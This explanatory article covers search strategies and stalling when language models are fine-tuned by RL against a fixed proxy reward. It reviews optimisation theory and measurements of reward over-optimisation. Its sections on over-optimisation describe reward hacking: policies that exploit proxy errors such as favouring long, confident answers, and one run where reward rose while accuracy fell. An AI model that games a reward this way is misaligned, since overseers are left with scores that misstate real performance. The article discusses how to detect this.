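# Search strategies and stalling in repeated fine-tuning against a fixed reward

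## What is searched, and what it means to stall

Fine-tuning against a reward trains a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful and to make models better at mathematics and programming. They often run it for thousands of updates with a scoring procedure that never changes. The scores may keep rising, or stop rising although better models exist, or rise because the model has learned to exploit a mistake in the scoring.

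The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of examples to copy. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The designers want to maximise the *true reward*, but nobody has a formula for it. Training therefore maximises a *proxy reward*, which can be a rule (such as whether the final number is correct), a second language model acting as judge, or a *reward model*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, with the size of the gap representing how probable the preference is. The proxy reward is *fixed* when nobody retrains or corrects it during training.

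Many recipes also penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. They keep a frozen copy of that model, the *reference policy*, and subtract from the reward a multiple of the policy's *KL divergence* from it, which measures (in nats) how far apart the two probability distributions are. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, that many recipes for reasoning tasks with checkable answers now omit this penalty.

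A few algorithms are common. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) makes gradient updates from freshly sampled answers and trains a second network to estimate how much better than expected each answer was. It also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, so that no single batch moves the policy far. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the second network, samples several answers to the same prompt, and compares each one with the group's average. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the weights. The model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n makes the search stronger. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-scoring answers, then repeats the cycle. Lambert calls a single round of this rejection sampling, and counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

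### One round of training

A *round* is one cycle of sampling, scoring and training. With GRPO it goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a fixed set.
2. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, say eight.
3. The checker or reward model scores every answer.
4. The trainer subtracts the group's average from each score. If two answers earn 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the good answers get +0.75 and the bad ones −0.25. (Common versions then rescale these numbers.)
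5. The optimiser nudges the weights to make the answers with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely. The KL penalty, if there is one, pulls back towards the reference policy.
6. The next round starts from the changed weights.

In expert iteration a round is longer, since the training step is a whole fine-tuning run. The proxy reward and the set of prompts stay the same from round to round, and so does the reference policy, unless the designers do a *reference reset*, which replaces it with the current policy. But the answers change as the policy is updated. The reward model was trained on comparisons between some earlier set of answers, so after enough updates it is scoring text unlike its training data. Its errors then begin to matter, which is the usual reason for using a KL penalty.

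### Three landscapes

People who study optimisation often picture a landscape where each point is a candidate solution, similar candidates lie close together, and height is the score. Sewall Wright introduced this picture to evolutionary biology in 1932. It is useful as long as one says what the points are. In fine-tuning they can be three different things, and people who talk about models "getting stuck" often switch between them without saying so.

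Suppose first that the points are all the possible answers to one prompt, and the height is the proxy reward. For a sum with a pass/fail checker, this landscape is very jagged, because changing one digit of the correct answer drops the score from 1 to 0. *Ruggedness* is how quickly the scores of nearby points become unrelated (biologists study it with the NK model, which has a parameter that controls it). Best-of-n sampling searches among these points, and ruggedness doesn't affect it because it never moves from an answer to its neighbour.

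Gradient training searches over settings of the model's weights, not over answers. The height at each setting is the *expected reward*, the average proxy score of the answers a model with those weights would write. A small change in the weights changes the probabilities of the answers only slightly, so the average also changes only slightly, even if similar answers have very different scores. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give a numerical limit on how fast the slope can change for the simplest kind of policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. Cliffs in the scores over answers are therefore not evidence of cliffs in the expected reward over weights.

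In the landscape that people care about, each point is a policy and its height is that policy's expected true reward. During training, researchers can estimate this height only through human judgements of samples or, in experiments, through a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for the true reward. A step that raises expected proxy reward may lower expected true reward.

The shape of the expected reward needs a little mathematics. For one prompt it is

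J = Σ π(y) · r(y),

the sum over all answers y of the answer's probability times its score. This is linear in the probabilities. Move one hundredth of the probability from an answer worth 0.2 to an answer worth 0.9, and J rises by 0.007, wherever the policy stood before. A landscape like that has no false summits. The KL penalty doesn't add any, because it is a convex function of the probabilities. The penalised objective has a single best policy, and Liu and colleagues give the formula: each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r(y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

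But training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting weights, and the softmax function turns the model's raw outputs into probabilities. The smallest case has two answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and a single weight θ that makes the good answer more likely as it increases. Expected reward is then 1/(1 + e^−θ), an S-shaped curve that bends upward on the left and so is not concave. The slope is 0.25 at θ = 0 but only about 0.007 at θ = −5, where the good answer has a probability of about 0.7%. The curve has no local optimum, yet a run that starts at θ = −5 will hardly move for a long time. Mei and colleagues give a case with three answers, with rewards 5, 4 and 4. When the best answer has the tiny probability 2ε, the policy's expected reward is almost a full point below the maximum, but the length of the gradient is at most 3ε.

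If every answer has its own weight, there are no real local optima over the weights. Mei and colleagues prove that ascent with exact gradients eventually reaches the best answer in this case, which sharpens an earlier result in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). But a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the others. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a policy with fewer weights than answers cannot represent every distribution. For such policies, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that exact gradient ascent can improve at every step and still end with all the probability on the wrong answer. These policies are linear toy models, and how much of this happens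 in a transformer with billions of weights is an empirical question.

### Small steps, restarts and jumps

*Local search* moves only by small changes from where it is, and ordinary gradient training is local search over the weights. How local it is came as something of a surprise. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten public models before and after RL or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (Small changes to a few weights can still change behaviour a great deal.)

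A *large jump* lands on a distant point without passing through the points between. In training, this could mean adding heavy random noise to the weights, or merging models by averaging the weights of separate runs. Ordinary runs also jump between answers. The policy sometimes samples an answer quite unlike its usual ones, and if that answer scores well, the update makes it more likely while changing the weights only slightly. Gradient training therefore searches locally over weights but not over answers, and whether it can move away from a poor habit depends on how often the policy samples the unusual answer.

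A *random restart* abandons the current point and searches again from a new, randomly drawn one. Rerunning fine-tuning from the pretrained checkpoint is the obvious counterpart, though not a restart in the textbook sense, because each run starts from the same pretrained weights. Only the random seed differs, which changes the order of the data, the sampled answers and the starting values of any newly added layers.

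Several measurements suggest that such reruns stay in the same neighbourhood. A common test is to measure performance at points along a straight line in weight space between two finished models. If performance doesn't dip, no barrier separates them. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) applied this test to two seeds of the same fine-tuning. The two weight changes pointed in very different directions (cosine between 0.07 and 0.36), but there was no barrier between the models, and they were functionally the same solution. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that fine-tuning image models after long pretraining also gives barriers near zero, whereas training from random weights is much more sensitive to small disturbances. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared two seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, against 37% by chance.

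Reruns can still be useful. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found sizeable differences between runs that used different seeds but were otherwise identical, especially on small data sets, and the best of many runs did much better than the average. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that on language tasks one pretrained model can lead to a small set of separate basins that generalise differently, so a rerun can end up in a different basin.

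Yang and Park (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in initialisation and data order, then fine-tuned each on the same new task, calculating angles between pairs of cities. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When they fine-tuned seven of these models with fourteen different seeds each, both the good and the bad models performed consistently, and only the borderline ones varied much. The models had six layers, the data were synthetic and the fine-tuning was supervised, so the setup is far from RL on a large model. If the result does carry over, the randomness that matters is in pretraining, and a true random restart requires a new pretraining run.

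### Four conditions that look alike

*Stalling* is a long stretch of training without improvement even though better policies exist. A flat curve can also have other causes. The policy may have reached the best point the KL penalty allows, in which case a weaker penalty will get it moving again. The task may be out of the model's reach. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about RL runs on one or a few GPUs, lists this among the first things to check when the solve rate is flat and the reward is above zero. Or the curve may be too noisy to read. One of Verma's rankings, made with 36 test samples, changed order when the number of samples rose to 500.

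Once these are out of the way, four conditions remain that are easy to mistake for one another.

| Condition | Proxy reward | What tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimum: no small change improves the policy, though better points exist further off | Flat | Small weight changes lower the score; the straight line to a better model dips on the way |
| Plateau: the score hardly changes nearby | Flat, or creeping upward | Scores of sampled answers barely differ; small weight changes have almost no effect |
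| Loss of the best answers from the samples | Rising, then flat | Given many tries, the starting model solves prompts that the trained one no longer solves |
| Over-optimisation: true reward falls while the proxy rises | Rising | A human or a separate reward model rates later versions lower |

A local optimum is the hardest of these to establish. In a model with billions of weights, a few hundred random nudges that all lower the score prove little, because an untested direction may raise it. A gradient estimated from a very large batch is better evidence. The straight-line test is good at ruling out a local optimum, because if the score rises all the way along the line to a better model, small steps could have reached that model. A dip in the score along the line proves less, because a curved path may avoid it.

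*Reward variance*, the spread of scores among the answers the policy is likely to write to a prompt, is a well-founded measure for plateaus and takes little compute to estimate. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low reward variance makes the landscape flat and progress slow, however accurate the reward model is. Even if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the policy can learn very slowly from it when the scores are all nearly the same.

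GRPO shows this most clearly. When all the answers in a group earn the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the reward gives no direction. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted such cases in one run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. They made up 58.77% of 16,882 steps, rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. Zero variance can mean either that the problem is too hard for now (all eight answers are wrong) or that there is nothing left to learn from it (all eight are right), and the group's average distinguishes the two. If the reward is zero from the start, Verma would also check the code that extracts the final answer, since a bug there looks the same as a hard problem.

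Training itself can also make the variance vanish. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes how RL can drive a model towards a suboptimal solution with less varied behaviour, which limits what later training can do. Once a better kind of answer stops appearing in the samples, no update can reinforce it. Theorists use the term *coverage* for, roughly, how readily a policy samples the best answers, and when coverage collapses, training stalls even without a local optimum. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward still improves, the KL divergence settles and each answer looks fine by itself, so only measures of the whole distribution, such as diversity, show the loss. The comparison with the starting model in the table is a better test than diversity alone, because low diversity is harmless when the remaining answers are the best ones.

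*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where raising the proxy reward also raises the true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model still gets high proxy scores on new prompts, but the proxy does not quite measure the right thing. When the high scores come from exploiting a specific error in the proxy, such as rewarding long and confident answers, this is called *reward hacking*. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

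Researchers cannot detect this from the proxy's curve alone, so they need a separate measure. Lambert's book describes one method, which is to split the preference data in half and train two reward models, one to train against and one only for monitoring. In his example, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. Researchers often plot such results against KL divergence instead of training steps, as they did to produce the scaling curves of over-optimisation. The check is worth making before changing the search strategy. A restart or a jump may free a run from a local optimum, but if the proxy is already rising at the expense of the true reward, a stronger search will only exploit the proxy's errors sooner.

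## Optimisation theory: small steps, restarts and jumps on smooth and rugged landscapes

Which search strategy works better depends on the landscape, and most of the proven results concern bit strings (sequences of zeros and ones) rather than neural networks. A bit string has a fixed number of neighbours, one for each bit that could flip, so "small step" and "local optimum" have exact meanings and many results follow from elementary probability. The theory also assumes that the score being maximised is the true reward, not a proxy for it.

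### A landscape with adjustable ruggedness

The standard test case is the NK model of the biologist Stuart Kauffman. A solution is a string x of N bits. Each bit contributes an amount that depends on its own value and on the values of K other bits, its partners, and the score is the average contribution:

F(x) = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ(xᵢ; the K partners of bit i), summed over all N bits.

A bit and its partners have 2^(K+1) possible settings. Each setting gives the bit a fixed contribution, drawn at random, usually between 0 and 1. With K = 2, every bit has a table of eight random numbers.

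When K = 0, the bits don't interact, so each has a better value regardless of the others. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and a climb that flips one bit at a time, keeping only improvements, reaches it in at most N steps (about N/2 from a random start). Restarting would only discard the progress already made.

With K = N − 1, each bit's contribution to the score depends on every other bit. A single flip replaces all N contributions with fresh random numbers, so neighbours have unrelated scores. A string is a local optimum if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours. These N + 1 scores are independent draws, each equally likely to be the highest, so a string is a local optimum with probability 1/(N + 1). The average number of local optima is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), which is about 93 for N = 10 and almost 50,000 for N = 20.

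Climbs on this landscape are short. Suppose the climber always moves to a randomly chosen better neighbour, and let u be the fraction of all strings that score higher than the current one. Each move lands on a random one of the better strings, which multiplies u by a random number between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a number averages −1, so ln u falls by about 1 per step. The climb ends after roughly ln N steps, when u is near 1/N, because the N neighbours then probably include no better string.

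Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, used a rougher argument in which every step exactly halves u. This gives an upper bound of log₂(D − 1) steps for a string with D neighbours, which they note is an overestimate because it ignores the variation. With 1,000 neighbours, the two formulas give about 7 and 10 steps. Kauffman and Levin compared their bound with the immune system, where antibody-producing cells mutate and the cells that bind best multiply. The relevant stretch of DNA has about 1,000 single-letter neighbours, and typically six to eight letters change as binding improves to its maximum. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because antibodies start from a middling score, which shortens the climb, and no data at the time showed whether the binding strengths of neighbouring antibodies are in fact unrelated.

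A greedy climber, which always moves to the best neighbour, stops even sooner, after fewer than two steps on average. From any one starting point, a climber can reach only a tiny share of the local optima. For chains of 64 amino acids with unrelated scores, Kauffman and Levin count about 1.5 × 10^80 local optima, of which a climber starting from the worst chain could reach at most about 10^18.

The starting point therefore matters a great deal. In Levinthal's model of companies in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect on its later form when the landscape has several peaks, because the starting position influences which peak it finds. Yang and Park's small transformers may be a parallel in machine learning, since their fine-tuning results depended largely on the pretraining run.

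More complicated systems also have lower peaks relative to what is possible. With K = N − 1, the score is an average of N random numbers, so scores cluster around 0.5 as N grows. A typical local optimum scores about 0.57 when N = 100 and about 0.53 when N = 1,000. Kauffman and Levin find the same drift towards the average in a wide class of systems, and treat it as a limit on what selection can achieve.

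### Measuring ruggedness

Most problems lie somewhere between these extremes, and autocorrelation is a common way to place them. One takes a random walk, notes the score at every step, and computes the correlation between scores that are s steps apart. In the NK model a single flip replaces K + 1 of the N contributions on average and leaves the others alone. The correlation between neighbours is therefore

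ρ(1) = 1 − (K + 1)/N.

The one-step correlation ρ(1) is close to 1 for K = 0 when N is large, and exactly 0 for K = N − 1. Over s steps the correlation decays roughly as ρ(1)^s. It drops to about 0.37 after roughly N/(K + 1) steps, a distance called the correlation length. For N = 64 this length is about 21 steps with K = 2 and under 7 with K = 8. The correlation length also makes "large jump" more precise, since Kauffman and Levin's long jumps are those that go beyond it.

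The method needs only a score and a definition of a neighbour, so researchers can use it on programs as well as bit strings. However, Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019) note in *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* that it fails to detect neutrality, meaning moves that leave the score unchanged. Neighbours have similar scores on both a gentle slope and a plateau, but a hill climber makes progress only on the slope.

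On a plateau, small steps amount to a random walk. In the extreme case one string scores 1 and all the others score 0, and then no strategy beats trying the strings in any order without repeats. For N = 20 that takes about 524,000 tries on average. If a fraction p of all points is good and nothing in the score points towards them, random draws need 1/p tries on average. (For language models the nearest equivalent of p is solution density, the share of random weight perturbations that improve the score by at least a given margin.)

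### What large jumps cost

A jump far beyond the correlation length lands on a score that is, in effect, an independent draw from all the scores on the landscape. Among the first t draws each is equally likely to be the best, so the t-th draw sets a new record with probability 1/t. The average number of records in n draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which grows like ln n. A thousand draws give about 7.5 records, of which 5.2 come in the first hundred. Getting twice as many takes about 1.8 million draws.

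The waiting times follow from the same symmetry. After t draws, the next m set no new record if the best of all t + m is among the first t, which has probability t/(t + m). This equals one half when m = t, so the median wait for the next improvement after t jumps is another t jumps. After 1,000 jumps, for example, an even chance of improvement takes 1,000 more. The average wait is infinite because extremely long waits are not rare enough to keep it finite. These results hold for any distribution of scores without ties. Kauffman and Levin likewise expect their long-jump results to hold on a vast number of rugged landscapes.

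In an NK landscape with N = 64 and K = 2, a jump is the better choice from a string with an average score, and a small step is better from a string with a high score. From an average string, a random distant string and a random neighbour each have a one-half chance of scoring higher, but the distant string's score typically differs by more than three times as much. From a string three standard deviations above the average, a random distant string scores higher with a probability of about 1 in 740. A neighbour's chance is about 1 in 3 by a normal approximation (1 in 5 with K = 8), because it shares most of the string's contributions.

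Distant search is therefore worthwhile at the start, while the current solution is mediocre, and again at a local peak, where no neighbour is better, although a successful jump may take a long time to find. In between, climbing is far more efficient. Computer experiments on evolution show the two kinds of move working together. *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) used inversions, mutations that reverse part of the genome, as the large changes on an NK landscape. An inversion that raised fitness came only after a long wait and then triggered a burst of further changes, as one would expect if a successful jump lands at the foot of a new slope.

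### What restarts cost

A random restart is a long jump followed by a climb. It compares peaks with peaks, which is usually a much better lottery than comparing random points. Suppose one climb reaches a good region with probability p and the climbs are independent. The chance that at least one of n climbs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each climb has probability p = 0.05 of reaching a region, 14 climbs give a 51% chance of reaching it at least once, and 59 give a 95% chance. When p is small, the numbers of climbs needed for even odds and for a 95% chance are close to 0.7/p and 3/p, so a region that one climb in a thousand reaches requires almost 3,000 climbs for a 95% chance.

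Independence is a strong assumption here. A hidden property common to all the climbs could make the success probability 0.1 in half of all problems and zero in the other half. The average would still be 0.05, but the chance that at least one of 59 climbs succeeds would be just under 50%, and no number of further climbs could raise it above 50%. Repeated fine-tuning runs share a pretrained checkpoint, and their outcomes are dependent in the same way if the checkpoint determines whether they can reach the good region at all.

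A search that restarts must also decide how long to let each climb run before giving up. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman answered this question in 1993 for Las Vegas algorithms, which always return a correct answer but take a random amount of time. Suppose a run finishes after 10 steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise needs 10,000. Letting every run finish takes about 8,000 steps on average. Stopping each run at 10 steps and restarting takes 50 on average, since one run in five succeeds.

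Someone who knows the distribution of running times can calculate the best cutoff and use it every time. For those who don't, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman gave a universal schedule of run lengths:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever two runs of some length have failed, the schedule adds one run of double that length. In the fifteen runs shown, the runs of each length (1, 2, 4 and 8) take eight units of time in total. Because the schedule divides the time evenly between possible cutoffs, its expected time exceeds that of the best cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. No other schedule can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the distribution is unknown.

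These results apply less directly to optimisation, for which Aleti and colleagues found few theoretical results on restarts. It is clear when a Las Vegas algorithm has succeeded, but a training run that levels off at 70% accuracy gives no sign of whether 80% was possible, so there is no natural point at which to stop restarting. Restarts save time only if a run that has lasted a long time is less likely to finish soon than a new one. If every run needs a long warm-up before it makes progress, stopping a run early wastes its warm-up.

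### Kicks and cooling

Iterated local search keeps most of the current solution. The search climbs to a local peak, flips several bits at random (the *kick*), and climbs again. It repeats this cycle, usually keeping the new peak if it is at least as good as the old one. The size of the kick is difficult to choose, because after a small kick the next climb returns to the same peak, and a very large kick is just a random restart.

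A constructed example shows why a moderate kick can be much better than a fresh start. Suppose a problem consists of ten separate blocks of bits, and a climb solves any given block with probability 0.3. A fresh start has to solve all ten at once, which happens about once in 170,000 climbs. A kick scrambles one randomly chosen block, climbs again, and keeps the result if it is no worse. A typical first climb leaves seven blocks unsolved, and solving them this way takes fewer than 90 kicks on average. Good solutions to this problem lie close together because they agree on most blocks, and a fresh start discards what they share. If good solutions were scattered at random, a kick would have no such advantage.

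Aleti and colleagues judge kicks less favourably. They generated 14,000 small landscapes of three to nine variables, which stood for the part of a larger solution that a kick could change. They assigned scores at random in half of the landscapes and let neighbours' scores differ by at most 1 in the other half. For each landscape, they calculated the probability that a climb would end at the best setting of the variables. A probability near 1 meant that changing those variables could not lead to a better solution.

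On the landscapes with random scores, the median probability fell from 1 with three variables to 0.01 with nine, so larger kicks gave more chances of escape. Where neighbours had similar scores, it stayed above 0.9 even with nine variables, and only 10 of 1,000 landscapes allowed an escape. Aleti and colleagues argue that neighbours have similar scores in most practical problems, because a small change usually affects only a few terms of the score. They recommend random restarts as the default.

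The recommendation goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment compared kicks on two kinds of landscape but did not compare kicks with restarts on the same problem. The smooth landscapes also had so few variables, and such a tight limit on the differences between neighbours, that they contained almost no inferior peaks to escape from. In the block example, neighbours also have similar scores, since a flip affects only one block in ten, but each block has its own inferior peaks, and scrambling a block can free it from one. Whether a kick helps therefore depends on more than how similar neighbours' scores are. The study does show that a kick of fixed size can work on a rugged landscape and fail completely on a smooth one.

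An experiment with learned search rules supports the same conclusion. In *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution*, Amri Sakhri, Goëffon and colleagues (2025) used a tiny neural network (81 weights in its simplest versions) to choose each bit flip, based on how every possible flip would change the score. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the weights to maximise the best score found within 2N moves. The network had no memory and could flip only one bit at a time, so any method it learned for escaping local optima had to work within those limits. The table gives average scores on 100 new landscapes with N = 64. When no flip improved the score, both hill climbers flipped a random bit.

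| K | Climber taking the best flip | Climber taking the first improving flip | Learned rule using ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.701 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.742 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.739 |

With K = 1 or 2, the network learned to take the best available flip almost every time. In one typical run with K = 2, it reached a local peak after about 25 moves and stayed there because the basins were too wide for single flips to escape. With K = 4 or 8, one version learned to prefer small improvements and another the median improvement, which kept them from reaching the first peak too quickly. When no improving flip was left, the network made the *worst* possible move and then climbed again, though not by the best flip, which would have taken it straight back. This rule did not work well on smooth landscapes.

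The gain at K = 8 (0.739 against 0.714) is about 0.7 of the standard deviation among random strings, assuming contributions drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A kick of one bad move was enough to escape narrow basins but didn't help with wide ones. This agrees with Aleti and colleagues' contrast between rough and smooth landscapes, but the experiment included neither random restarts nor larger kicks, so it doesn't show which of those works better on smooth landscapes.

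The learned rules also differed in how well they carried over to another problem. Amri Sakhri and colleagues took rules trained at K = 8 and tested them on a different family of bit-string problems with much larger score differences. On one set with 64 variables, the rule that used ranks scored 195.4, the best-flip climber scored 187.1, and the rule that used raw score changes scored −2.9. This last rule had learned what counts as a small improvement on the training scale, so it chose moves poorly on the new one.

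A search can also use a range of kick sizes. A common mutation rule flips each of N bits with probability 1/N, which gives one flip on average and rarely more than a few. Aleti and colleagues describe newer rules that draw the number of flips from a heavy-tailed distribution, so most moves are small but very large ones still occur. These rules have proved especially useful on landscapes with many peaks.

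Simulated annealing escapes local peaks through many small downhill moves. At each step it picks a random flip, which it always accepts if it is an improvement. It accepts a loss of size Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the *temperature* T falls as the search goes on. At T = 1 it accepts a loss of 1 about 37% of the time, and at T = 0.2 less than 1% of the time. The search can therefore cross shallow valleys early on, but by the end it is an ordinary climb. Splitting a descent into small steps doesn't make it more likely, because the acceptance probabilities multiply. A total drop of 3 at T = 0.5 has probability exp(−6), or about 1 in 400, whether it takes one step or ten, not counting the chance of picking those flips. Annealing therefore leaves shallow peaks easily but, once it has cooled, rarely leaves peaks surrounded by deep valleys.

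### One peak can still take too long to reach

A search can be slow even on a landscape with only one peak, because the path to the top may be extremely long. Computer scientists call a landscape *semismooth* if it has a single peak and still has a single peak when any of the bits are held fixed. From every starting point, some route reaches the peak in at most n upward flips, where n is the number of bits, but a search may miss it. On one such landscape, the Klee–Minty cube, an upward path visits all 2^n strings before it reaches the top. With 50 bits, that path takes more than 10^15 steps.

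Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, identify a class of landscapes, called *conditionally smooth*, where many common methods avoid this. In these landscapes the bits have a partial order of dependence, so some may be unrelated. The wrong value of a bit may be better at first, but once all the bits before it have their optimal values, its optimal value is always better. Such a landscape has one peak and a short route to it from everywhere. If bits interact only in pairs, one can check in polynomial time whether a landscape belongs to the class.

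The paper proves upper limits on the expected number of steps for several strategies. For 100 bits in ten groups of ten, where each group depends on the earlier groups, a climber that picks a random improving flip needs fewer than 2,000 steps on average. Simulated annealing, after an initial period in which it still accepts many losses, needs at most on the order of n² steps. A third method finds every bit whose flip would help and then flips a random selection of them together. It needs fewer than 60 moves but must test all 100 flips before each one. Unlike the blind jumps that obey the record law, these jumps use information about the slope.

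Steepest ascent, which always takes the largest improvement, can be exponentially slow on the same kind of landscape. On one family of problems with 7n bits, it makes at least 2^n moves. If the search takes a random improving step with probability ε and follows its usual rule otherwise, its expected time is less than 1/ε times the bound for the random climber. With one random step in ten, that is less than ten times the bound. Greedy choice also shortened the climbs in Kauffman and Levin's analysis, and the learned rules abandoned greedy choice at K = 4 and 8. The best flip was reliably a good choice only on the smoothest NK landscapes.

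A search may fail to reach even a local peak in a reasonable time. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez note that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no algorithm can quickly find a local peak on every landscape. A search that has made little progress for a long time may therefore still be far from a peak, and anyone who abandons it as "stuck in a local optimum" may have misdiagnosed the problem.

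### Which strategy suits which landscape

| Landscape | Small steps | Fresh restarts | Kicks and large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, one peak (K = 0) | Reach the peak in at most N steps | Throw away progress | Blind jumps waste effort; flipping several helpful bits together saves moves |
| One peak, long routes | Some rules take exponentially long | Have no second peak to find | Random uphill moves, or jumps along the slope, are fast if the landscape is conditionally smooth |
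| Plateau | Wander without direction | Help if some starts lie off the plateau | Blind draws need about 1/p tries |
| A few wide basins (low K) | Quickly reach a nearby peak | Help if climbs are independent | Small kicks slide back |
| Many peaks, good ones clustered | Stop early | Lose what the good peaks share | Moderate kicks do best |
| Many peaks, good ones scattered | Stop early | Need about 3/p climbs for 95% success | Kicks have no advantage over restarts |
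| Unrelated scores (K = N − 1) | Stop after about ln N steps | No better than random sampling | The t-th draw is a record with probability 1/t |

Training a pretrained network with gradients breaks several of the assumptions behind this table. A climber on a bit string must test all N neighbours to know that it has reached a peak, whereas backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in neural networks, estimates the slope for every weight from a single batch of samples. An update then moves many weights at once in directions that should help, so it is more like Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez's slope-guided jumps than single flips. The step bounds still don't apply, because they concern bits with an order of dependence, and nobody has shown that the weights of a language model have one.

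The counts of local optima don't apply to fine-tuning either, because they assume that neighbouring points have unrelated values, whereas expected reward changes smoothly with the weights. A smooth function can still have many peaks, but 2^N/(N + 1) doesn't estimate their number.

Starting points differ even more, because the theory starts from a random point and fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. A network with random weights writes gibberish and scores zero on almost any task, so a jump to a random point would nearly always tie with other failures and lose to the starting model. The record law would greatly overestimate the chance that such a jump succeeds. Adding noise to the pretrained weights is a kick, since it preserves most of what the model has learned. Reruns from the pretrained checkpoint are not independent draws, so the figure of 59 climbs may be far too low.

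The theory also assumes that scores are exact and measure the right thing. Rewards in fine-tuning are averages over sampled answers, so when many candidates are compared, part of the best one's lead is due to luck. A proxy reward adds errors that more sampling doesn't remove. If the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and error are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average only half of the best candidate's lead over the mean comes from a higher true reward.

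## Measurements with a proxy and a true reward: what stronger search finds

Measuring the true reward through human judgements would mean paying people to rate thousands of answers at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of human raters.

Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained a smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, as they would on human ones, and used it as the fixed proxy. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against the proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and scored the answers with both models. The optimisation did not use the gold score.

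With both search methods, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, no measurement is necessary, because there is a formula (with natural logarithms):

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the fraction of answers with a lower proxy score than a given answer. For that answer to win best-of-n selection, the other n − 1 samples must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winning answers. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and only 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reaches much larger divergences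 because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes how quickly the true reward improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Their values depend on the method and on the reward model. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the policy is no better than at the start. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and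 bends down more gently. It can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment with n up to 60,000. The formula predicted the gold score well in that larger experiment. They found no simple formula that fitted the proxy score satisfactorily.

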